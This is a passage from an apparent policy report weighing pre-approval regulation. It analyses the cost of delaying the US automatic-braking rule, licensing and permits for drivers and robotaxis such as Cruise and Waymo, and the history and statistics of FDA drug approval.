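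The system must also decide to brake earlier at higher speeds. With hard braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared), a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 31 metres from 80 km/h. At 80 km/h it must therefore start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would hit the obstacle, twice as early as at 40 km/h. The driver may still intend to steer around the obstacle at that point, and a distant object is harder to identify. A system that must avoid every collision at high speed is therefore more likely to brake when it should not, unless its sensors and software improve.

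NHTSA thought that most cars would need only better software. It estimated that 5 per cent of new vehicles would also need an extra radar sensor, and put the total cost at $354 million a year. GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a summary by Congress's auditors, reports this as about $23 per vehicle. Carmakers replied that NHTSA had left out some of the cost.

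Europe and Japan applied an easier standard sooner. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required every new car to brake automatically for vehicles ahead since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. Japan's rule has covered new domestic models since November 2021 and existing domestic models since December 2025. Both rely on United Nations Regulation No. 152, which requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to about 40 km/h but only to reduce the speed of impact in faster tests, up to 60 km/h. NHTSA used parts of the international test procedures but wrote that its rule departs from them in "numerous and significant ways".

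The European and Japanese rules fit the usual pattern of a safeguard mandate. In the United States, basic automatic braking was mature and nearly universal by the early 2020s without a law, so a rule requiring only basic systems would have changed little. FMVSS 127 can add far more, but only if carmakers improve their systems.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021 required NHTSA to set minimum performance standards for automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles, so the agency could not rely on the pledge alone, but it could decide what level of performance to require. In June 2023 it proposed giving carmakers three years to meet most requirements and four to meet the hardest pedestrian tests in the dark. After receiving more than 1,000 comments, it kept the demanding tests but extended the deadline for all requirements to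 September 2029. Safety groups welcomed the result. In statements collected by NHTSA, an official of Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, called the rule "a vital baseline for every new car".

Toyota, Volkswagen, a small sports-car maker and the industry's main trade association asked the agency to reconsider. They wanted it to let drivers switch the system off, tolerate contact at up to 10 km/h, and pass a car that avoided the target in, for example, five runs out of seven. The number of runs matters because no system performs identically every time. A car that avoids the target 99 times in 100 still has an 18 per cent chance of touching it at least once in 20 runs. Carmakers must therefore build in a large margin to be confident of passing.

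In its reply, NHTSA (2024) refused all three requests. It pointed to IIHS tests at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run had risen from 10 to 56 per cent between the 2023 and 2024 model years. The trade association objected that IIHS had tested no car at a higher speed. It also argued that NHTSA's own test cars proved little because their makers had designed them only to satisfy the 2016 pledge. NHTSA took the tests as evidence that the new standard could be met, because one car had managed every scenario at least once without being designed for it.

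On 17 January 2025 the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, and NHTSA (2025) delayed its November 2024 amendments until 20 March. The original standard stayed in force. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the government then asked the court to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule, and the carmakers did not object. The case was still on hold in April 2026.

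NHTSA had by then decided to seek a two-year extension, which was already on its regulatory agenda for spring 2025, according to the law firm Sidley. It formally proposed the extension on 24 November 2026. Small carmakers would also get two more years, until September 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

NHTSA's main evidence is a set of preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the vehicles had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency says an early deadline would put systems on the road before they could meet the standard. It has also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. Its announcement included no failure rates, so outsiders cannot yet tell how far the 2025 models fell short.

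Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. This alliance of consumer, medical and police groups and insurance companies argued that carmakers, who already fit some form of automatic braking to 90 per cent of new cars, should manage the rest in three years. The 90 per cent figure shows that they can supply the basic feature, but it is weak evidence that they can meet the new tests. The stronger objection to the delay is that the deadline was supposed to make carmakers improve. A regulator that proposes an extension almost three years before the deadline weakens that pressure and is partly responsible for any slow progress afterwards.

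In its December announcement, IIHS took no position on the delay and advised car buyers to check for automatic braking until the federal rule takes effect.

### What two more years would cost

NHTSA announced in 2024 that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year (362 and 24,321 in the rule itself). The benefits cannot reach that level in 2029, the standard's first year, because only a small share of the cars on the road would meet it by then.

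The annual cost of $354 million covers upgrades to one year's new vehicles, roughly 15 million of them at $23 each. NHTSA compares this with "lifetime" benefits, which it values at $7.61 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and $6.18 billion at 7 per cent. These values would not differ so much if all the benefits came in the first year, so the 362 lives are best understood as the number that one year's new vehicles would save over all their years in use. Once every vehicle on the road complied, the same number would be saved each year.

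A two-year delay lets two more years' worth of vehicles onto the road without the required braking systems. On NHTSA's figures, this would lead to up to 724 more deaths and about 48,600 more injuries, most of them in the 2030s and 2040s. Carmakers and their customers would save about $0.7 billion, and the public would lose benefits that NHTSA valued at $12 to $15 billion.

The loss would be smaller if some of those vehicles met the standard anyway. If *s* is the share that would do so without a deadline, the number of lives lost is:

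2 × 362 × (1 − *s*)

That gives 543 if a quarter of the vehicles comply early and 362 if half do. NHTSA expected in 2024 that many models would comply early, because carmakers would upgrade the brakes whenever they redesigned a car. Its tests of 2025 models make a high share of early compliance less likely. Cars that narrowly fail the tests would still prevent some of the crashes, which reduces the loss further.

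The estimate also depends on NHTSA's assumption that, without the rule, carmakers would keep adding automatic braking voluntarily. Its cost figure covers only upgrades to existing systems. The 362 lives should therefore be in addition to those that existing systems already save. If the estimate counts some of those lives again, delaying the rule would lead to fewer deaths than it implies.

Today's automatic brakes probably save more people than the upgrade would. Rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in 2019, so a 42 per cent reduction would save about 750. Elsewhere in the rule, NHTSA uses a much narrower count of 394 deaths a year, which would give about 165. Cars and light trucks also killed about 4,100 pedestrians in frontal collisions in 2019, and a 10 per cent reduction would save about 400 of them. If every vehicle had existing systems, they might prevent between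 570 and 1,150 deaths a year. This range is rough because PARTS measured serious injuries and deaths together, the pedestrian estimate is very uncertain, and some cars in 2019 already had the brakes. Most of the benefit will come as old cars leave the road, whatever happens to the deadline.

A delay could still save lives if systems built in a hurry caused enough crashes by braking for no reason. Those crashes would have to kill about 360 people for each year's new vehicles to cancel out the lives saved by the better brakes. NHTSA published no estimate of this harm with its proposal, and the 2024 standard already includes two tests for false braking.

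NHTSA could also have delayed only the hardest requirements. When it compared alternatives in 2024, it combined deaths and injuries into "equivalent lives". At the lower discount rate, it estimated that braking for vehicles ahead would save 388 equivalent lives a year, braking for pedestrians in daylight another 85, and braking for pedestrians in darkness another 165. Postponing only the tests in darkness would have delayed about a quarter of the benefit. The high-speed tests with a vehicle ahead are also causing trouble, so carmakers would probably have needed more time for those too, but a staged deadline could have kept the daylight pedestrian tests and the slower vehicle tests on schedule for 2029.

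## What has permission before use done for road safety?

American carmakers added belts, air bags and automatic brakes under rules that let them sell cars without prior approval. Other parts of road safety require permission. Governments license drivers, European authorities approve car models before sale, and California issues permits for self-driving cars. Driver licensing has the longest record of evaluation because many states and countries tightened their rules in the same way at different times.

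### Admitting new drivers in stages

An ordinary driving licence gives new drivers full privileges as soon as they pass the test. Under graduated driver licensing, learners first drive only with a licensed adult, then alone with restrictions such as a night curfew or a passenger limit, and finally get a full licence. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and American states followed from 1996.

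*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies of these schemes for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. Among 16-year-olds, crashes fell by a median of 15.5 per cent in the first year (range 8 to 27), and injury crashes fell by a median of 21 per cent (range 2 to 46). Each median comes from only five studies. The studies differed too much to pool into one estimate, but crashes fell in every jurisdiction.

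None of this evidence comes from randomised trials, according to *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*. Most researchers compared crash rates before and after a law, and many corrected for changes among older drivers. The correction can be large. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* reports that after a 2007 law, crashes fell by 37 per cent among drivers aged 16 and 17, but also by 15 per cent among those aged 25 to 29. If crashes among the younger drivers would have fallen by the same 15 per cent without the law, the law reduced them by about 26 per cent (1 − 0.63 ÷ 0.85).

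The Cochrane medians are based on crashes per 16-year-old in the population, including those who don't drive. A fall can mean that young drivers became safer or that fewer of them were on the road. Rates per licensed driver also generally fell, so both probably happened.

Some young people may wait until the rules no longer apply to them. Most American schemes cover only drivers under 18, and *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* cites studies that found more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds where the schemes were strong. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed 136,643 people and found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to complete the full programme, did better on the licence exam than exempt applicants aged 18 to 24. Australian states typically apply their rules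 to everyone under 25, which leaves little reason to wait.

Testing and teaching alone seem to achieve less than graduated licensing, which also limits the conditions in which beginners drive. Russell and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no evidence that formally trained drivers crash less often. Stronger graduated licensing schemes seem to prevent more deaths, although Russell and colleagues could not tell which restrictions matter most.

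### Approving cars before sale

If Europe's type approval, which they must get before sale, makes cars safer than American self-certification does, European cars should protect people better in comparable crashes.

*Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2015) compared the safety of cars built to European and American standards. American carmakers' trade association paid for the research during trade talks between the EU and the US. The study combined detailed crash records from both regions and used three statistical methods to separate the effect of the cars from differences in roads and driving. Cars built to European standards had a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side crashes, while cars built to American standards had a lower risk in rollovers. European driver's-side mirrors also seemed to prevent more lane-change crashes.

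These results compare two sets of standards, so they are little evidence of whether it matters who checks compliance. Under the same standard, approval adds protection only if it catches faulty models that self-certification would have let through, and the study did not measure that. National death rates can't settle the question either, because Canada reduced road deaths faster than the United States even though both rely on self-certification.

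Approval makes a more visible difference when a carmaker wants to sell something new. ETSC's *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* (2025) contrasts how the United States and Europe treated Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver assistance system that needs constant supervision. American drivers could use it while Tesla reported incidents and federal officials investigated. European rules kept it off the road because it had not passed type approval. The briefing does not establish whether drivers supervising the system crash more or less than others, so it does not show whether keeping the system off the road saved lives.

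### Who must approve a car that drives itself

In the United States, self-driving software doesn't need federal approval before it goes on the road, though NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. Some of the agency's equipment standards assume a human driver, so a maker that wants to remove the steering wheel may need an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025 the agency said it would propose changes in 2026 to the standards on gear selectors, wipers, defrosting and lights for vehicles without manual controls. The existing standards act as an accidental licence because they can keep a vehicle off the market, but they don't test how well it drives. If they were relaxed, the federal government would still have no check on driving ability before launch.

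Britain chose a national licensing scheme. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can be used as self-driving, and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. The safety principles that guide authorisation must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027, so the scheme has no safety record yet.

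California has the longest experience. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for testing with a safety driver since 2014, and for driverless testing and public deployment since 2018. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies could test with a driver by June 2026, and six had received permits to test without one.

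Until April 2026 a company could move to the next stage without completing a set number of test miles. New rules require 50,000 miles with a safety driver before an ordinary car can go driverless, and 500,000 for a heavy truck. The threshold for cars is too low to show that a vehicle is safer than a human driver. On the benchmark that the robotaxi company Waymo uses, human drivers in its cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 in 50,000 miles, so most average drivers would cover that distance without one. Even with no injury crashes, a car would need about 800,000 miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it beats the human rate, and about 14 million to show the same for serious injuries. The 50,000 miles can reveal that a car drives very badly, especially if officials learn how often the safety driver had to take over.

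### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. The city had complained that self-driving cars were blocking traffic, sometimes for hours, and had asked the utilities commission to set safety requirements before allowing expansion. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise charge for rides around the clock across the city. Within days its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

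On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise met officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. The DMV learned about the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

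On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never got those permits back, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

The August decision wrongly let Cruise expand despite warnings. Because Cruise needed permits, the state was then able to stop its driverless operation within weeks, without first proving a defect in court.

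### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, supplies most of the evidence on driverless safety because it publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by Waymo researchers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. It compares the company's crashes with police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusting for where in each city the cars drove, and finds no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main reductions as 85 per cent for suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent for pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent for crashes at intersections.

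Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reduction was still 90 per cent compared with the newest human-driven cars, so modern equipment explains little of it.

The most useful check, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), came from researchers with no stake in Waymo. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Self-driving companies must report far smaller bumps than human drivers must, so the researchers read each crash report and kept only the 22 per cent of crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about.

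| Comparison | Who did it | Driverless miles | Main reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano, police reports | Waymo staff, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | 85% in serious injuries |
| Liability claims | Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
| IIHS, police-reportable crashes | Insurers' research institute | About 50 million | 68% in all crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
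| Waymo, running total to June 2026 | The company | 271.3 million | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in crashes with serious injury or death |

IIHS's estimate of a 68 per cent reduction is probably too low. It assumed that Waymo reports every qualifying crash, but human drivers fail to report about half of theirs. If half of the comparable human crashes were missing, the true reduction would be 84 per cent. Waymo crashed 35 per cent less often than human drivers in San Francisco and 76 per cent less often in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

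Waymo has now driven enough miles to compare its rate of serious crashes with that of human drivers, but not its rate of deaths. Its latest figures, covering 271 million miles, imply about three crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so that distance would normally produce only three or four deaths.

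The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right comparison for estimating how many lives robotaxis would save by replacing average drivers. Streetsblog USA argues that the human standard is far too low, and Britain's "careful and competent" driver is a stricter test. All these figures describe one company. Its competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

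### What the permits contributed

Waymo's record in Phoenix suggests that the company's own caution matters more than California's permits. Arizona let Waymo operate without comparable stages of approval, yet Waymo had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, compared with 0.67 in San Francisco, where the human rate is more than three times as high. California's DMV also used its powers sparingly. The Assembly paper counts only two companies that the DMV acted against before 2026, Cruise and Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021 after its software shut down.

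Uber's history is weak evidence for permits. In December 2016 the company ran self-driving cars in San Francisco without a test permit, and California's DMV revoked their registrations. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where one of them killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car had a safety driver, who was not watching the road, so California's basic permit might not have prevented the crash.

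Waymo's record after it had its permits is stronger evidence. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) counts 13 incidents in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo stopped its freeway service, filed a federal recall for a software update and later resumed the service. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closure, on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

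On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, using a power it had gained in April to restrict part of a permit. Waymo can return once it shows it has fixed the problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo then restricted its freeway service in other states too, though no regulator had required it to.

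Permits thus seem to have done more by letting regulators stop or limit a service than by testing it before launch. That power probably influences firms even when regulators don't use it, as Carpenter and Ezell argued about drug companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the firms' caution is due to the regulator. The April rules require every permit holder to report its total mileage, which may fill the gap in the data and could let researchers compare other companies with human drivers.

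### What waiting costs

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, the number of extra crashes from delaying them is roughly the miles delayed multiplied by the difference in crash rates. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles and its own cars have 0.01. At those rates, its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash for every five million miles of human driving they replace.

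The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to cities including San Diego and Sacramento on 21 November 2025. The utilities commission approved it in mid-August 2026 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). If Waymo had driven 250,000 miles a week there during the nearly nine months between the two decisions, there would have been about 30 fewer injury crashes, including about two fewer serious-injury crashes.

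Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, which reduces the safety benefit. Of the 61.5 million miles that Waymo drove in California from 2023 to September 2025, only 32.3 million were with passengers. A rider who leaves a car at home replaces one human mile with about 1.9 Waymo miles, which cuts injury crashes by about 66 per cent rather than 82, although human taxis make empty trips too. Someone who would otherwise have taken a train doesn't get this benefit.

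Delaying driverless cars would lead to few additional serious-injury crashes at today's scale. Waymo estimated that its cars prevent one such crash every eight days while driving over four million miles a week, so shutting down the service for a year would lead to about 46 more. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. If driverless cars covered 1 per cent of that with Waymo's safety advantage, a year's delay would lead to thousands more serious-injury crashes.

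Jonathan Adkins heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety officials. In its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he argues against waiting, objecting that the public expects self-driving cars to be flawless while tolerating the deaths that human drivers cause. That is a good argument for letting Waymo expand on city streets, where it has a long record.

The case for allowing full-scale deployment is weaker for a newcomer. Suppose a new company's cars are either as safe as Waymo's or twice as dangerous as human drivers. Over ten million miles, they would prevent two serious-injury crashes in the first case and cause about two more in the second, so full-scale permission would be expected to reduce crashes only if the cars were more likely to be safe than dangerous. A small pilot limits the harm while the company gathers evidence.

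Freeways are still in that early stage even for Waymo, because its published comparison covers only surface streets. Neither the company nor the DMV has a published record showing whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers on freeways.

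## What has approval before sale done in medicines and medical devices?

Drug regulators required small pilots long before anyone proposed them for robotaxis. A company has to test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and usually thousands before selling it. American law has required evidence of safety before sale since 1938 and evidence of effectiveness since 1962, so researchers have had decades to measure what this kind of licence prevents and delays.

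### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals to find out which doses are poisonous and which organs they damage. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I usually involves 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy, and shows what dose people can tolerate. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients take the drug, which gives the first indication of whether it works. Phase III typically involves several hundred to 3,000 patients. Researchers randomly assign them to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment, so that the groups differ only by chance.

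Patients on a useless drug can do better than the comparison group by luck. Trial designers therefore set a threshold in advance, usually one that a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. They recruit enough patients to give a drug with the expected benefit an 80 or 90 per cent chance of passing.

FDA staff reanalyse the company's data, inspect its factories and often consult outside experts. Approval covers particular uses, which the label must state along with the dose and known side effects. The company may advertise the drug only for those uses, although doctors can prescribe it for others. After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can ask for more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of the system is the trials, not the agency's decision.

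### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, and in 1938 Congress required evidence of safety for the first time. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, according to the agency's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

In September 1960 an American company, Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors in dozens of countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired physician and pharmacologist. She refused to approve it because the company had too little clinical evidence, especially on long-term toxicity. She held out when the company pressured her and her superiors. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to babies born with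 missing or shortened limbs. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, puts the worldwide total at more than 10,000 babies.

Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but about 20,000 patients still took it in a loosely run clinical trial. While the application was pending, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors. The patients included at least 207 pregnant women, 17 of whom reported babies with deformities. No law required the doctors to keep records or follow up their patients, so the true number may be higher.

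The scandal revived a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had feared was losing momentum, and Congress passed it in October 1962. The FDA now had to approve each drug explicitly, and it gained control over human trials. Companies had to report side effects and, in most trials, get patients' informed consent. They also had to show that a drug worked, which Kefauver wanted because he believed companies were charging high prices for drugs of doubtful value. The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but the new controls on trials addressed what had gone wrong in the United States.

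Kelsey's demand for more data delayed thalidomide for over a year, long enough for doctors elsewhere to discover the harm. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believed, perhaps rightly, that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped the drug, partly because of the rodents the tests would have used. A licensing authority can still protect people just by waiting while other countries take the risk, although this would not work if every country waited.

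The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy. Doctors and patients had to register, and women had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception.

### The fall in new drugs

Two years before his paper on car safety, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 law had cost patients far more than it saved them. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single active ingredient that nobody has sold before. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

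*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* and *P* measure recent prescription sales and spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of drugs already introduced. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

He then looked at how sales of new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. If companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, sales of their new drugs should have dropped once doctors learned the truth, but they barely did. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

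His equation rests on only 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation explains that drop with market conditions, but the post-war run of discoveries may have been ending. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law.

Britain is a useful comparison, because both of these changes should have affected it too. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. That is a fall of 54 per cent relative to Britain, compared with the 66 per cent that Peltzman's equation implies for the later period. This suggests that the law had a large effect, though a somewhat smaller one than Peltzman claimed. He thought the comparison understated the effect, because British firms that relied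 on American customers had also developed fewer drugs.

His evidence on ineffective drugs is weaker. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 (20 per cent) as ineffective or poor value beside an alternative, against 9 of 94 (10 per cent) from 1964 to 1970. These numbers were too small to rule out chance. He also counted only new chemical entities. Companies had been launching about 298 other new products a year before 1962, most of them combinations of existing drugs, and launched 94 a year afterwards. Peltzman left combinations out of his estimate of waste, although he acknowledged that the association's experts were highly critical of them. The estimate also covers only wasted money, not the harm to patients who took a useless drug instead of a good one.

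### Waiting for drugs that other countries already had

Critics of the FDA called the gap between American and foreign approvals the "drug lag". Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. *The drug lag* (1989) found that the gap persisted from 1977 to 1987, when Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. Among drugs that both countries eventually got, Britain's average lead was about five years and America's about two and a half.

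GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the 132 applications that the FDA received in 1975. By May 1979 the agency had approved 69 of them, after an average of 20 months. The FDA itself accounted for 17 of those months. Only one application was approved within six months. GAO also found that 13 of 14 important drugs approved between 1975 and 1978 had been available abroad two months to 12 years earlier.

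Approval delays probably led to some patients' deaths. Econlib, an economics website, cites Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, was delayed for five years and people took more dangerous pills instead. The figure is uncertain because some of those deaths may have been suicides by people who would have found another method. Faster access also harmed patients in Britain, where practolol, a heart drug that never went on sale in the United States, damaged some users' eyes.

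Congress later shortened the wait without lowering the standard of evidence. In 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviews, and in return the agency committed to deadlines. According to the FDA, the argument over the drug lag then died down, which suggests that much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers.

### Drugs that did not work

The 1962 law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had approved on safety alone. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment of more than 3,400 drugs. Thirty panels of six experts considered some 16,000 uses. They found only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. After further trials and court cases, the FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

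This is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's claim that the market had already penalized bad drugs. The discrepancy may be partly because the review covered combinations and many ineffective drugs sold poorly. But doctors were still prescribing some of them in the 1970s, and the FDA had still not finished the review in 1984, more than 20 years after the law, when it was 98 per cent complete. Removing an ineffective drug from the market took far longer than refusing to approve it would have.

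The review also shows how little companies had known, or been willing to prove, about their own products. After 1962 many of them set up controlled trials for the first time, which gives some historical support to Carpenter and Ezell's point that a veto makes firms test more than they otherwise would. The AI Now Institute, which studies technology policy, draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski to argue that the rules created a field of expertise as well as screening drugs. The FDA publishes edited versions of companies' documents and its own analysis of their data, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Doctors everywhere can use this knowledge, so a comparison that counts only new drugs misses part of the benefit.

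### How much evidence to demand

The usual 2.5 per cent threshold is the same for a fatal cancer and a mild illness. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the threshold would be if it were set to minimise the total harm to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the method in an earlier version with the same title.

They treat a wrongful approval as exposing patients to side effects for no benefit, at a cost of *c*₁ each. A wrongful refusal leaves patients with the disease, at a cost of *c*₂ each. Using American health statistics, they scored both costs on a scale where 0 is perfect health and 1 is death. Side effects came out at 0.07, pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and prostate cancer, which doctors can treat much better, at 0.05. If *N* people have the disease and half of all candidate drugs work, the expected cost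 of a decision is proportional to:

*N* × (*c*₁ × *α* + *c*₂ × *β*)

Here *α* is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial and *β* the chance that a working drug fails. The full model adds the cost of the trial itself, because some participants take a useless drug and a longer trial makes everyone else wait. For a trial of a given size, the threshold that minimises the cost is:

*λ* = *d* ÷ 2 − ln(*c*₂ ÷ *c*₁) ÷ *d*

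To pass, a drug must beat the comparison by *λ* standard errors, conventionally 1.96. A working drug would beat it by *d* standard errors on average. In the model, a trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, so *d* is 2.83. Missing a working drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, so *λ* falls to about 0.6, and a useless drug has a 28 per cent chance of passing.

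| Disease | Harm per patient | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These are the 2015 results. The 2019 version gives 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the FDA's usual standard is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient for some milder ones.

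Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and 50 of them work. Using a conventional trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working drug, regulators would approve 45 of those and one or two useless ones. Using the proposed trial, they would approve 49 working drugs and 14 useless ones. Patients would gain four working drugs and about 13 more useless ones, which is worthwhile if missing a working drug is ten times worse than approving a useless one. But doctors would not know which 14 of the 63 approved drugs to avoid.

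The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the candidates work. If only one in ten did, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would let through about 8 per cent of useless drugs. The model also sets the harm of refusing a drug at the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured patients, whereas many cancer drugs add only months of life. Correcting either problem makes the best threshold stricter, but only correcting both, or assuming a very low success rate, would bring it down to 2.5 per cent for pancreatic cancer.

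The FDA already treats serious diseases differently. It has four programmes that speed up reviews or accept indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign of a different statistical threshold in the programmes' published descriptions. The agency recently issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence and are the subject of *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026). A company using these methods must state how likely it thought success was before the trial, which is one of the numbers this calculation needs.

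### Two routes for medical devices

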